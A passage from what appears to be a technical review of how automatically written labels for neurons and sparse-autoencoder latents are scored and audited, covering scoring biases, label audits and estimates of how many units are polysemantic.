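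Most pipelines avoid the Socrates problem by deliberately adding activating examples. If half of those examples mention Los Angeles, the scorer gets that half wrong, and balanced accuracy falls to about 0.75. But the score falls only if the activating examples include Los Angeles. A scorer that tests labels on top examples has the problem described earlier for explainers, because a sense that activates the unit less strongly may never appear in the sample.

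### Top examples plus random ones

OpenAI's scoring in 2023 combined top examples with random ones. If the worked example were scored this way, with 25 activating contexts and 25 random ones, the umbrella label would fit all of the activating contexts and, on average, one or two of the random ones. Its correlation would be about 0.95, compared with 0.14 over all 1,000,000 contexts. In 28% of samples, the umbrella label would fit none of the random contexts, and its correlation would be 1, the same as the complete label's.

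The label "A" scores about 0.73 if the activating contexts reflect the true proportions of the senses. If sense A activates the unit most strongly and fills all 25 places, the label "A" scores 1 as well.

The distortion arises because activating contexts make up half of the test set but only a thousandth of all contexts. A scorer can correct for this by weighting the contexts. Suppose it tests the umbrella label on 100 activating and 100 inactive contexts. The label fits all of the activating contexts and about five of the inactive ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.98. But each activating context in the test represents 10 contexts, and each inactive one represents 9,990. With those weights, the label fits 1,000 activating contexts and about 50,000 inactive ones, so its precision is about 0.02. Both calculations use the same judgments of whether the label fits each context. The weighted estimate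 is noisy because it depends on a handful of false matches, but even a very noisy estimate would distinguish 0.02 from 1. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* recommends a correction of this kind for anyone who oversamples strong activations.

In human evaluation, raters usually look at a unit's top inputs and decide whether the label describes them, which measures recall on those inputs alone. This spares raters from judging inputs that don't activate the unit, but an umbrella label passes easily. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, designed a study for vision models that instead estimates how well a label fits the unit across all inputs. They kept the cost down partly by combining several raters' answers with a Bayesian method, which needed about a fifth as many ratings for the same accuracy.

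Direct evidence shows that simulation scores do not reliably pick out labels with good coverage. In *FADE*, Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) scored labels for 1,000 random neurons in Llama 3.1 8B on several criteria. One of these, purity, measures whether inputs that strongly activate a unit contain the labelled concept, averaged over activation thresholds. Its definition uses average precision but treats the label as the truth and the activation as the prediction, so it behaves more like recall in the terms used here. One unit in their study had a label that captured its main concept but still got a low purity, which they took as a sign that the unit was clearly polysemantic.

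They then picked out the 10% of Llama neurons whose labels had the best simulation scores. These labels were slightly better than average on two other criteria but worse on purity. Puri and colleagues suspect that the explainer, which its developers had tuned on simulation scores, produced labels that scored well on simulation at the expense of purity. A wrong label can also have low purity, so some of these neurons may not have an omitted sense.

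Some of a simulation score has nothing to do with the label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined OpenAI's published scoring data for 400 neurons in GPT-2 XL. The files list each neuron's top excerpts before the random ones. A rule that ignores the label and predicts activity throughout the first five excerpts correlated with the true activations at 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4 using the labels. Distinguishing the top excerpts from the random ones raises the score a lot, and a vague label can be enough to tell them apart.

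Chen found a similar weakness in the marked tokens of the fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia. In 91% of the activating excerpts, the strongest activation falls on the middle token, because the site crops them that way. A rule that answers yes whenever the middle token is marked had a balanced accuracy of 0.979 over 500 latents, compared with 0.838 for the language models that scored them. Chen had to reconstruct which tokens were marked. With randomly placed marks on the inactive excerpts, the rule's balanced accuracy falls to 0.880, still above the language models' 0.838.

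The language models don't seem to have relied on the middle token, since they rarely followed it in the few cases where it pointed to the wrong answer. So the stored scores may well reflect the labels. But a rule that never uses the label can score 0.979 on the same items, so a high score on them is weak evidence that a label is complete. Chen recommends publishing the best label-free score beside the real one and checking that scores collapse when the labels are shuffled. On ordinary text cut at random points, one commercial scorer had a correlation of 0.331 with the right labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones.

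### Inputs written to fit the label

Another way to test a label is to have a language model write new texts that fit it and check whether they activate the unit. This is a good test of precision. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a latent that Neuronpedia had labelled "web development instructions"; texts written from that label did not activate it at all. Another latent was labelled as responding to third-person singular verbs, but it actually responded to the word "Hates" in film titles.

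But the test can't reveal a missing sense. If the label is "A", the language model writes texts about A, which activate the unit, but it writes none about B or C. The comparison texts don't help either. In the worked example, a sample of 100 random contexts has a 97% chance of containing neither B nor C.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* traces the limitation to how these tests decide which texts contain the concept. They count a text as a positive only if a model wrote it from the label. Some of the ordinary texts will also contain the concept, so the list of positives is incomplete, and a measure that penalised missing positives would penalise correct labels. Researchers who use generated inputs therefore tend to choose inverse AUC or the mean activation difference, which avoid this problem because they are insensitive to missing positives, but this also makes them insensitive to missing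 senses.

One remedy is to measure precision on generated texts and recall on real activating texts, then calculate F1 from both, as Huang and colleagues did in their audit of OpenAI's labels. Alternatively, a language model can check every test input, including the ordinary ones, for the concept. This removes the false negatives but requires many more judgements.

### Harder negative examples

Random inactive examples often fail to show that a label is too broad. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the example of a latent that activates on the name "Tom", but only after "Hello". A label that mentions just "Tom" would get a perfect score on the usual tests, because their inactive examples seldom contain the name. For latents whose trigger could be written as an exact search pattern, the researchers compared the labels with the pattern. About half the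 labels were essentially perfect, and the rest tended, to varying degrees, towards high recall and low precision.

Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, also found that labels tend to be too broad and to ignore polysemanticity. They test labels on inactive sentences that are similar to active ones, which makes faulty labels much easier to catch. A variant of the test in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* has a similar purpose. It uses inactive examples that activate a different latent with nearly the same direction.

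In the worked example, suppose that every inactive context in the test fits the umbrella label. The umbrella label's balanced accuracy then drops from 0.98 to 0.50, no better than guessing. "A" stays at 0.85 and the complete label at 1, so the three labels are now in the right order. Harder negatives remove the incentive to cover B and C with a vague label, but they don't make the test more sensitive to the absence of B and C from a label, which only activating examples can expose.

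### When one label fits many latents

Testing one unit at a time partly hides the drawback of an umbrella label. A label that fits 50,000 contexts will probably fit many other latents too, and someone who searches for that label will get all of them. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, calls this sharing of one description by many units descriptive collision. It is the reverse of polysemanticity, in which one unit needs several descriptions.

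McCann counted repeated labels among 722 latents that researchers had labelled by hand for an earlier project. The latents came from two language models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. The 722 latents had only 235 different labels, and 82% shared a label with at least one other latent. The label "Plural nouns" covered 101 latents in 18 locations across the two models. Identifying one of the 722 latents takes log₂ 722, or about 9.5, bits of information. Its label supplies 6.65 bits on average, leaving 2.85 bits, about the uncertainty of a choice among seven latents.

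The labellers used optional notes to record some of the detail that their labels left out. They noted that particular "plural nouns" latents were active in algebra, in scientific writing or in several languages. Of the 70 latents with notes, 39 had a note with a hedge such as "mostly" or "except".

These figures probably overstate how often labels collide in general. The most common labels in the collection mostly concern grammatical number, such as "plural subjects" and "promotes singular verbs", and labels are most likely to repeat when so many latents relate to one topic. People wrote all of the labels, and McCann expects machine-written ones to be worse but did not measure them. Not every collision is a mistake, since latents in different layers may represent much the same thing.

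An ordinary detection test can't show whether a label distinguishes a latent from others, because it involves only one latent. McCann proposes two corrections. The one that takes less compute divides a label's score by the number of latents that share it. That would cut the score of "plural nouns" by a factor of 101 even for a latent that activates only on plural nouns, so it seems too blunt to use on its own.

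The more promising correction compares each latent with its neighbours, the latents that are active on the most similar sets of texts. A judge receives the latent's label, one text that activates only this latent, and one that activates only a neighbour. The score is how often the judge picks the text that activates the labelled latent. If the label "plural nouns" fits both latents equally well, the score will be about 0.5. McCann estimates that using eight neighbours and four pairs of texts for each would take about 32 times as much compute as an ordinary detection score, and has not yet run it.

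This comparison might also expose omitted senses, though McCann designed it for another purpose. Suppose the unit from the worked example is labelled "A" and its closest neighbour is a monosemantic latent for A. Texts that activate only the unit would mostly be about B or C, while texts that activate only the neighbour would be about A. A judge going by the label would pick the wrong text nearly every time, so the score would fall well below 0.5.

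### Omissions that the better measures miss

F1, intersection over union, correlation, cosine similarity and AUPRC pass both NeuronEval tests, but the team says that passing is necessary but not sufficient for a measure to be reliable. For example, adding the same constant to all of a unit's activations changes nothing important about the unit, yet after this change in one of the team's experiments, cosine similarity could barely be used to distinguish correct labels from incorrect ones.

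The team also compared the measures on units with known meanings, such as the output neurons of image classifiers, by checking whether correct labels scored higher than incorrect ones. Correlation did best, at 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing gives about 0, but it scored 0.66 when computed on top-and-random samples. People trained these units to have one meaning each, so they may not be a good guide to polysemantic units in the middle of a network.

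Even correlation can rank an incomplete label above a complete one if the senses activate the unit at different strengths. In the worked example, suppose that contexts from A activate the unit at a level of 10 and contexts from B and C at a level of 2. The correlation for "A" rises from 0.84 to 0.99, while the correlation for "A, B or C" drops from 1 to 0.90 because that label gives the scorer no reason to predict weaker activations for B and C. To score higher, the complete label would have to specify how strongly each sense activates the unit, and labels almost never do.

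F1 has a related weakness because it depends on how strong an activation must be to count. With a threshold of 1, all 1,000 contexts count as activating and the complete label scores a perfect 1. With a threshold of 5, only the 700 contexts from A count, so "A" scores 1 and the complete label 0.82, the reverse of the original result. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* uses the threshold that works best on a small set of validation units. That is reasonable for units with one known meaning, but for a polysemantic unit it can unintentionally determine whether the weaker senses count at all. Per-sense scoring could avoid this by testing each sense on its own activating examples, but only for senses that someone has already found.

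## Audits of published labels

Nobody knows for certain what the units on a site like Neuronpedia respond to, so an auditor has to collect inputs that activate each unit, compare them with its label, and interpret any mismatches. The fullest audit of this kind is from 2023, but it directly examined whether the mismatches come from meanings the labels leave out.

### OpenAI's highest-scoring labels

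Huang and colleagues examined OpenAI's labels for GPT-2 XL the same year OpenAI released them. They randomly sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 labels that had scored at least 0.8.

The team tested each label for false alarms and misses. To find false alarms, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the label and write a sentence around each one. A phrase that failed to activate the neuron lowered the label's precision. To find misses, they searched a large body of text for strings that did activate the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether each string fit the label. Strings that didn't fit lowered the label's recall. The team checked the test sentences by hand and found over 95% valid. Most of the mistakes involved labels about spelling, because GPT-3.5 has no direct access to the letters inside a token. The team used a small program for those labels instead.

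On average, OpenAI's best labels had a precision of 0.64, a recall of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.56. This was much better than chance, since the same labels paired with random neurons had an F1 of 0.00. Even so, more than a third of the phrases that fitted the labels did not activate the neuron.

F1 had a correlation of -0.1 with OpenAI's score. All 300 scores lay between 0.8 and 1, and a narrow range tends to weaken any correlation. Still, the result gives no reason to trust a label that scored 0.95 more than one that scored 0.82.

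Huang and colleagues give an example of how a poor label can get a high score. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000" and its label is "year 2000 and 2001". Half of what the label covers is wrong, so its precision is 0.50. The error would lower OpenAI's score only if "2001" appeared in one of the five random excerpts. If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", that happens about 0.5% of the time.

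These are four of the labels from the audit, with examples of what the neurons did:

| Label | Fits and activates | Fits but does not activate | Activates but does not fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | "Wednesday" | "Thursday" | "Philadelphia" |
| Color-related words | "violet", "pink" | "magenta" | A sentence about opening a bakery |
| The word "most" and words related to comparison | "most people" | "most talented" | A sentence about palpable hostility |
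| Technology-related words, specifically focusing on Linux and robots | "Raspberry Pi" | "Ubuntu" | A sentence about a restraining order |

Omitting a sense lowers a label's recall but not its precision, so omissions could explain the recall scores in the last column but not the precision scores in the column before it. The average precision is 0.64, so many of these labels must also be wrong about the sense they do name.

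The team then tested whether the labels help locate the neurons that the model uses for a concept. For example, GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. The team replaced a neuron's activation with its activation when the prompt says 2000 instead of 2023, and checked whether the output changed to 2001. They found no task in which changing a single neuron had this kind of effect. Changing many neurons at once could have it, but on most tasks, neurons chosen using OpenAI's labels and scores worked no better than random ones. Neurons whose activations tracked the relevant words worked much better than either. Even a label that correctly describes one of a neuron's meanings may therefore be a poor guide to where the model represents that concept.

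### What the misses consist of

Huang and colleagues suspected that many neurons encoded several concepts and that the labels covered only some of them. To check, they read 100 labels that had misses.

In at least six cases, the neuron also activated on the opposite of the labelled concept. One neuron had a label about the word "below" and activated on "above". Another was labelled "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". The team tested it with pairs of sentences that differed only in an adjective, such as a pandemic with a "negligible" or a "drastic" impact on the economy, and its activations were similarly distributed on both sets. These neurons hardly have two unrelated senses, because a better single label, such as "how big a change is", would cover both opposites.

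The "days of the week" neuron may be another case of this. It consistently activated on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and the days that failed to activate it did not follow "on". So it seems to respond partly to a grammatical slot, which a weekday or a website can fill. ("Philadelphia" opened its sentence, so there must be more to this neuron than that.)

In most cases, however, the neurons activated on inputs that were unrelated to the label but formed coherent concepts of their own. This is direct evidence that even OpenAI's best labels often left out whole meanings.

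Omitted senses do not necessarily account for most of the missing recall. Huang and colleagues give no count beyond "the majority", and even an exact count of labels would not settle the question. Suppose that 60 of the 100 labels omitted a sense and that every label had the same number of misses. Omitted senses would account for 60% of the missing recall if they explained every miss for those 60 labels, but only 6% if they explained a tenth of those misses.

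The reading in the audit also had no control group. Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators usually found patterns even in the top examples for random directions, so some of the coherent concepts in the audit may be patterns of the same kind.

Weak activations may also have caused some misses. The audit counted any activation above zero, and GPT-2 XL's neurons produce a small positive output whenever their summed input is slightly positive. OpenAI's claim for its best labels covered only a neuron's strongest activity, so the audit held them to a stricter standard. However, a second version of the test suggests that weak activations were not the main problem. The team fitted a simple linear classifier to each neuron's activation, which could set the cutoff somewhere other than zero. If weak activations had caused most of the misses, a higher cutoff should have removed them and raised F1 a lot,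 but F1 rose only from 0.56 to 0.60.

The recall figure depends on the mix of test sentences. The paper's definition of recall covers every activating sentence in the test set, including those that GPT-3.5 wrote to fit the label. If 13 of the 20 GPT-3.5 sentences activate the neuron, and the team adds 13 activating sentences that don't fit the label, recall is 0.50. With 26 such sentences added instead, it would be 0.33 for the same neuron and label. The published 0.50 therefore doesn't estimate how much of a neuron's activity in ordinary text the label covers, and nobody can neatly divide the missed half into omitted senses, faint activations and noise.

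### Labels with no definite scope

Some mismatches depend on how one reads the label. Huang and colleagues quote the label "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" and ask whether it includes question marks. Many of OpenAI's labels likewise give a general concept, then a narrower one after "specifically", "particularly" or "mostly". This wording leaves it unclear whether the neuron should also activate on the rest of the general concept.

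A label's precision and recall depend on how it is read. Suppose a label could mean either full stops alone or both full stops and question marks, and a text contains 90 full stops and 10 question marks. If one neuron activates only on the full stops, the label is perfect on the narrow reading but has a precision of 0.90 on the broad one. If another neuron activates on all 100 marks, the label is perfect on the broad reading but has a recall of 0.90 on the narrow one. An auditor who always chose whichever reading gave the higher score would pass the same label for both neurons.

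The phrase "related to" is even vaguer, and Huang and colleagues found it in more than 30% of OpenAI's labels. "Mentions of pizza and related food items" might cover all Italian food, the ingredients of a pizza, or both. The team left out test sentences with this ambiguity, so vague wording probably affected the published figures less than it would affect people using the labels.

Loose wording can also hide that a unit has several senses. The first half of the label "technology-related words, specifically focusing on Linux and robots" looks like an umbrella label and the second half looks like a disjunctive one, so a reader can't tell whether the neuron has one broad sense or two narrow ones.

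Huang and colleagues concluded that labels might be better written in a programming language or some other formal notation. In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) developed such a notation for latents. It has separate symbols for an exact string, a word in all its grammatical forms and a category of meaning, and it can join these in sequence or with "or". Its labels did about as well on standard scores as labels in ordinary English.

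They also asked 24 AI experts to write phrases that would activate a latent, given only its label. One latent activated on times followed by "p.m.", and its English label described a reference to time, "specifically indicating hours in the 'p.m.' format". One participant took this to mean any evening time and left out "p.m.". Everyone who had the formal label included it. Participants did as well or better with the formal labels on nine of the 12 latents.

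A formal "or" makes clear whether a label names one sense or two. Boggust and colleagues use their notation to describe, for example, a latent for both clothing and the name Ernest. But they say the notation does not solve polysemanticity. For a latent with many entangled concepts, the explainer still wrote an incoherent list that included "by", an opening bracket, "last", "then" and an arrow.

### Smaller audits of latent labels

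Most labels now in use describe latents, and nobody seems to have repeated the 2023 audit on them in the same detail. Several smaller checks cover parts of the question.

Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested Neuronpedia labels for latents in Google's Gemma 3 27B on 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian, with the Serbian in both Latin and Cyrillic letters. Karne selected latents that activated on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose labels described a topic or meaning. In the deepest layer tested, these latents failed to activate on 7% of English paraphrases, 26% of the Serbian sentences in Latin letters and 35% of the same sentences in Cyrillic. A label like "political leaders" applies to a sentence in any alphabet, so these failures make its precision lower than a test in English would suggest.

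Karne then read 60 of the cases in which a latent had failed to activate on the Serbian version of a sentence. The label at least partly fitted the latent's top examples in 92% of these cases, but the labelled concept was at least partly present in only 58% of the sentences. In the other 42%, the latent had activated on the English and Russian versions even though its label didn't fit the sentence.

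A label can fit the top examples and still miss part of what activates the latent. The missing part may be a separate sense or a wider version of the same one. For example, a latent labeled "emergency preparedness" activated on a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands, which one could call an emergency. Karne was the only reader, and all 60 cases involved a latent that had failed in Serbian, so the 42% does not apply to labels in general.

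Parkhamchuk and Payne, in *automating interpretability with agents 2*, used Delphi, EleutherAI's labelling software, to label the first 50 latents in one layer of Gemma 2 2B, and judged that 19 of the labels failed. Seven were too broad or too narrow, seven described the input when the latent was better understood through its effect on the model's output, three were unclear or long-winded, and two were factually wrong. They do not say how many of the labels that were too broad or too narrow missed one of the latent's meanings. They also found that the top examples often looked clean, while the weaker activations, over 98% of the total, looked much noisier.

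A human expert wrote that one of Parkhamchuk and Payne's latents activates on "so" or "thus" in "so far" or "thus far", and on "to" in "to date". This label scored 59% on the detection test, while Delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5%. Parkhamchuk and Payne think the qualifications in careful labels cause the scorer to make mistakes. If they are right, a pipeline that keeps the best-scoring label will sometimes discard a more complete one.

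Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, wanted to train a model on Neuronpedia's labels but found that they varied substantially in reliability. They had a language model score whether each latent's top examples shared a coherent pattern, how specific the label was, and how consistently the examples supported it. They trained only on labels that scored well enough. A low coherence score could mean that a latent responds to nothing recognisable, or to several recognisable things with nothing in common.

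### A diagnosis of 16,384 latents

The largest audit, in *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), has the same ambiguity. The paper introduces a visual tool for finding out why labels fail, which three interpretability researchers used on all 16,384 latents of a sparse autoencoder for one layer of Gemma 2 9B. For each latent, the tool shows 20 activating examples, five from each quarter of the activation range. It also shows labels from three explainers (Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite), with fuzzing, detection and embedding scores for each label.

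Each expert worked alone for about two hours and sorted the latents into five categories. They settled the category of 88, 85 and 106 latents by hand, and classifiers trained on their decisions sorted the rest. These are the final shares:

| Category | Meaning | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-explained | The labels capture the pattern that the examples share | 51.3% | 46.2% | 44.7% |
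| Noisy activation | The examples are mixed and have no coherent pattern | 43.5% | 45.0% | 46.5% |
| Missed context | The labels omit a shared topic, domain or tone | 4.5% | 1.5% | 3.6% |
| Missed syntax | The labels omit a shared surface pattern, such as a prefix | 0.4% | 7.2% | 5.0% |
| Incoherent splitting | Two latents divide one concept arbitrarily | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

In an example of incoherent splitting, one latent activated on words that begin with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state", which had its own latent.

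The experts agree on the two large categories but disagree on the small ones. Expert 1 ended up with 70 latents under missed syntax, based on three manual decisions, and Expert 2 ended up with 1,187, based on six.

To check the results, one author worked with a language model to produce reference answers for the 233 latents that at least one expert had sorted by hand. Averaged over the five categories, F1 scores against these answers were between 0.60 and 0.65 for the experts and between 0.23 and 0.29 for the classifiers. These latents were harder than most, because the tool had steered the experts towards ambiguous cases. Kim and colleagues consider the results good enough to identify noisy activation as the main failure, but not to diagnose individual latents.

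They also sorted the latents by automatic score alone. Of the latents that the reference answers put under noisy activation, this method classed 58% as well-explained. A latent can therefore get a respectable score even when a careful reader finds no common pattern in its examples.

The categories "missed context" and "missed syntax" are both for labels that omit something, and together they cover 5% to 9% of latents. In both, the omitted pattern is by definition one that the activating examples share. For example, the label "Tom" incompletely describes one sense of the latent that activates only when "Hello" comes before the name. Neither category covers a label that fully describes some of the examples and ignores the others, and there is no category for a latent with several coherent senses.

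The expert would most likely classify such a latent as noisy activation. Suppose a latent had the same invented mix of senses as the earlier neuron, so that its 20 examples included about twelve citations, five HTTP requests and three Korean passages. The label "academic citations" would fail because the tool's instructions require a label to match all the examples. The expert would then look for a pattern that the labels missed and find nothing that all 20 examples share, which would leave noisy activation as the remaining choice.

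A latent with three senses could also be classed as well-explained, which would be correct if the explainers had listed all three. But a latent with a rare secondary sense could be put in that class by mistake. Twenty examples can easily miss a sense with a 5% share, and if it appears only once, an expert may dismiss that example as an outlier.

The 43% to 46% of latents under noisy activation are therefore neither a count of polysemantic latents nor an upper limit on their number. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that polysemantic latents may need their own category. Separating them would change the remedy. Kim and colleagues recommend retraining the autoencoder to deal with noisy activation, because better prompts for the explainer would not help. That is probably right for a latent that responds to nothing recognisable, but one with three clear senses could be kept and given three labels.

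## Surveys of how many units have several senses

A label can omit a secondary sense only if the unit has one, so the share of polysemantic units is an upper limit on the share of labels with this fault. Researchers have estimated by hand what share of neurons in image models are polysemantic. The evidence is less direct for latents, which are supposed to have one sense each.

### Formulas for image neurons

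Senses are easiest to count in image models, because people have outlined and named the contents of thousands of photographs. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) used an image collection annotated with 1,105 concepts, including scenes, objects, parts of objects and colours. The annotations cover individual pixels, so researchers can compare where a neuron activates with where an image shows water, for example.

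They studied the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, a network that recognises types of scene. For each neuron they kept the strongest 0.5% of activations, over all positions in all images, and ignored the rest. An earlier method, NetDissect, would label the neuron with the one concept that best matches these places, as measured by intersection over union. Mu and Andreas searched for a formula instead:

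1. Score every concept on its own and keep the ten best.
2. Extend each of the ten with every other concept, using "and", "or" or "and not". Score the results and again keep the ten best.
3. Repeat until the formulas contain ten concepts, then take the best one.

With three concepts, the formula for one neuron is "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

A neuron with a long formula does not necessarily have several senses. NetDissect labels neuron 106 "bullring", which scores 0.05. The neuron's ten-concept formula scores 0.17. It lists pitches, baseball fields and courts for tennis, badminton and volleyball, and excludes football fields. "Sports fields other than football fields" would cover nearly all of the formula. Someone has to read each formula to decide whether its concepts belong together.

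Mu and Andreas examined 128 random neurons and judged that 40, or 31%, responded to at least some unrelated concepts. Of the other 88, 50 had formulas whose words were clearly related, such as several kinds of tower. Ten had formulas for a concept with an exception, such as water that isn't blue. The remaining 28 had formulas whose words looked unrelated, although the images shared a visual pattern. For example, the images for "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" shared vertical rails, which the annotators had not marked.

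If they had judged by the words alone, they would have counted 68 of the 128 neurons as polysemantic, or 53%. The definition of "unrelated" can change the result by 22 percentage points, while the sampling error is about 8 points in either direction.

The formulas also fit the neurons loosely. Average intersection over union rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with ten, and longer formulas added little. If the formula's area and the neuron's active area are the same size, a score of 0.099 means that only 18% of each overlaps with the other. The unexplained part could contain further senses. Other explanations that Mu and Andreas suggest are noisy activations, neuron errors, and concepts that nobody annotated.

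### Five ranges of activation

The strongest 0.5% of a neuron's activations may not be typical of the rest. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, extended the method to all of a neuron's activations above zero. They used K-means, an algorithm that groups similar numbers, to divide these activations into five ranges of strength, and searched for a separate three-concept formula for each range. They estimated most formulas' scores instead of computing them, which cut the time for one search from about an hour to less than two minutes.

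They then inspected 128 random neurons from the same layer of a ResNet-18 and judged about 85% of them polysemantic. Neuron 368, for example, had formulas about windmills, closets and amusement parks in different activation ranges. Neuron 455's ranges were related, because it responded to streets in all of them, in more specific settings as the activation rose.

Much of the difference between 31% and 85% probably comes from the stricter rule. La Rosa and colleagues counted a neuron as having one sense only if the formulas for all five ranges were related. Suppose that every range had a 31% chance of containing something unrelated, independently of the others. Then the share of neurons with at least one such range would be

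1 − 0.69⁵ ≈ 84%

The close match is partly luck, because a neuron's ranges are not independent and the formulas were shorter than in the earlier study. But it shows that checking five ranges instead of one could account for the whole increase, even if weak activations were no more mixed than strong ones.

The weakest activations also seem to carry little meaning. In the lowest range, 93% of neurons had a formula like "black OR blue OR grey", sometimes with a very general concept such as sky. The share was 37% in the second-lowest range and at most 1% in the top three. The search produced the same kind of formula in every range of an untrained network, so La Rosa and colleagues treat it as the default result for activations with no recognisable concept. They don't say how they counted these formulas, but they can hardly have counted every one as an unrelated concept, because the total would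 then have been at least 93%.

They describe the judgement as subjective and the numbers as only an indication. The 31% figure is more relevant to a label that describes a neuron's strongest activations. The figure is higher for a label that has to cover everything above zero, though 85% may be too high if some of the mismatches involve ranges with no real sense. The method can also miss senses, because it groups activations by strength, not meaning. Two senses that activate a neuron equally strongly end up in the same range, where three concepts may not be enough to describe both.

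There is no comparable count for language models, but the pattern is similar. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* reports that even the neurons most closely tied to a concept are consistently polysemantic, and that different concepts tend to activate a neuron at different strengths, with little overlap. The examples that activate such a neuron most strongly would therefore mostly show one sense.

### An index with a baseline

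Counts made by hand depend on who makes them, and a person who tries hard enough can split almost any set of images into groups. Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, tried to avoid both problems with a formula. They took the 50 image patches that most strongly activated each neuron in two late layers of ResNet-50, an image classifier. They converted each patch into a list of numbers using CLIP, a model that represents pictures and text in the same space. They then used k-means to split each neuron's patches into two to five clusters, choosing the number that separated them most cleanly.

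The index combines three scores, and each has its own null, a version of the data from which any real structure should have disappeared:

| Score | What it measures | Null |
|---|---|---|
| Separation | How far apart the clusters are | Rotate all the patches' representations at random |
| Class alignment | How well the clusters match the classes of the source images | Shuffle which patch belongs to which cluster |
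| Distinctness | How much better each cluster's best text description fits than its second-best | Use unrelated descriptions or shuffle them |

For each score, Gupta and Kumar compute how many standard deviations the real value lies above the average of 20 null values, then convert the result to a number between 0 and 1. A score no better than chance becomes 0.5. The index is the product of the three numbers, so a neuron at chance on all three scores gets 0.125.

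Neurons in the later layer scored much higher, with a median above the earlier layer's 75th percentile. Most high-scoring neurons split into two or three clusters. The index is a continuous score with no cutoff for calling a neuron polysemantic, so it doesn't give the share of neurons that are polysemantic.

The nulls are a limited control because a rotation leaves all the distances between patches unchanged, so it can't remove clusters that depend on those distances. Gupta and Kumar nevertheless report that separation distinguished real neurons from null ones almost perfectly, which is hard to reconcile with the null they describe.

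A more basic problem is that none of the three scores tests whether the clusters are unrelated. The distinctness score compares two descriptions of the same cluster, not different clusters. The class alignment score rises if a neuron for dog faces has one cluster of poodles and one of retrievers, even though "dog faces" describes both. Some of the increase in the later layer may therefore come from features that follow the classes more closely, rather than from more unrelated senses.

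The ranking of neurons is also unstable. A ranking made with 40 patches instead of 50 correlated with the original at only about 0.42, and distinctness scores from two text encoders correlated at 0.21.

Gupta and Kumar also tested whether the clusters affect activation in ten high-scoring neurons. Replacing an image's most activating patch with another from the same cluster raised the neuron's activation, but replacing it with a patch from the neuron's other cluster lowered it. This suggests that the clusters reflect some real difference. But the drop is puzzling if the neuron has two senses, because patches from both clusters were among the 50 that activated it most. Perhaps a patch activates the neuron strongly only in suitable surroundings.

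### A ranking test for latents

Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate the senses that neurons mix, so a smaller share of latents than of neurons should be polysemantic. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* that earlier work had suggested this without a proper quantitative comparison.

The largest survey of latents dates from October 2026. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Riteng Zhang and Xiaoqian Wang of Purdue University tested more than 28,000 latents from over 600 autoencoders, most of them for small language models such as GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. They wanted to know whether the latents that matter most are also the cleanest. They measured a latent's importance by its dominance, the share of all latent activation that it supplies on an input, averaged over inputs:

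dominance of latent i = average over x of fᵢ(x) / (f₁(x) + f₂(x) + …)

Latents contribute very unequally to an autoencoder's activation. In a typical autoencoder with thousands of latents, the ten that activate most often supply 7.8% of the activation on an input.

For each latent, an explainer (Mistral 7B, a small open model) wrote a label of at most 15 words from the 20 excerpts that activated the latent most strongly. The same model, as scorer, then received the label and three new excerpts, one each with high, medium and low activation, and had to rank them by activation. Only a perfect ranking counted, so random guessing would be right 17% of the time. Each latent had 20 such questions.

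The most dominant quarter of latents scored 61.8% on average and the other three quarters scored 64.1%. The gap is less than half a question out of 20, but it was too consistent to be chance, and 65% of the autoencoders had a gap in this direction. It varied with the autoencoder's design, which determines how the autoencoder keeps most latents at zero:

| Design | Dominant quarter | Difference from the rest |
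|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 61.5% | −5.9 points |
| TopK | 59.2% | −5.1 points |
| Matryoshka | 61.6% | −4.0 points |
| PAnneal | 67.1% | −3.2 points |
| Standard ReLU | 60.5% | −1.1 points |
| JumpReLU | 58.7% | +1.1 points |
| Gated | 60.8% | +1.7 points |

The last two differences were not statistically significant. Zhang and Wang suspect that JumpReLU and Gated autoencoders are exceptions only because their settings left too many latents active at once, a median of 691 per input for JumpReLU. When they controlled the number of active latents in artificial data, all 15 JumpReLU autoencoders but only three of the 15 Gated ones had a significant gap, so the explanation fits JumpReLU better.

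The pattern is also weaker in some larger models. The gap appeared in 75% of autoencoders for Gemma 2 9B, but in only 42% to 50% of those for three Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. If dominance made no difference, the expected rate would be 50%.

### What a low ranking score can mean

Zhang and Wang say that a good score on the ranking test shows only that a label predicts the latent's activation, not how many concepts the latent represents. A low score does not show how many either.

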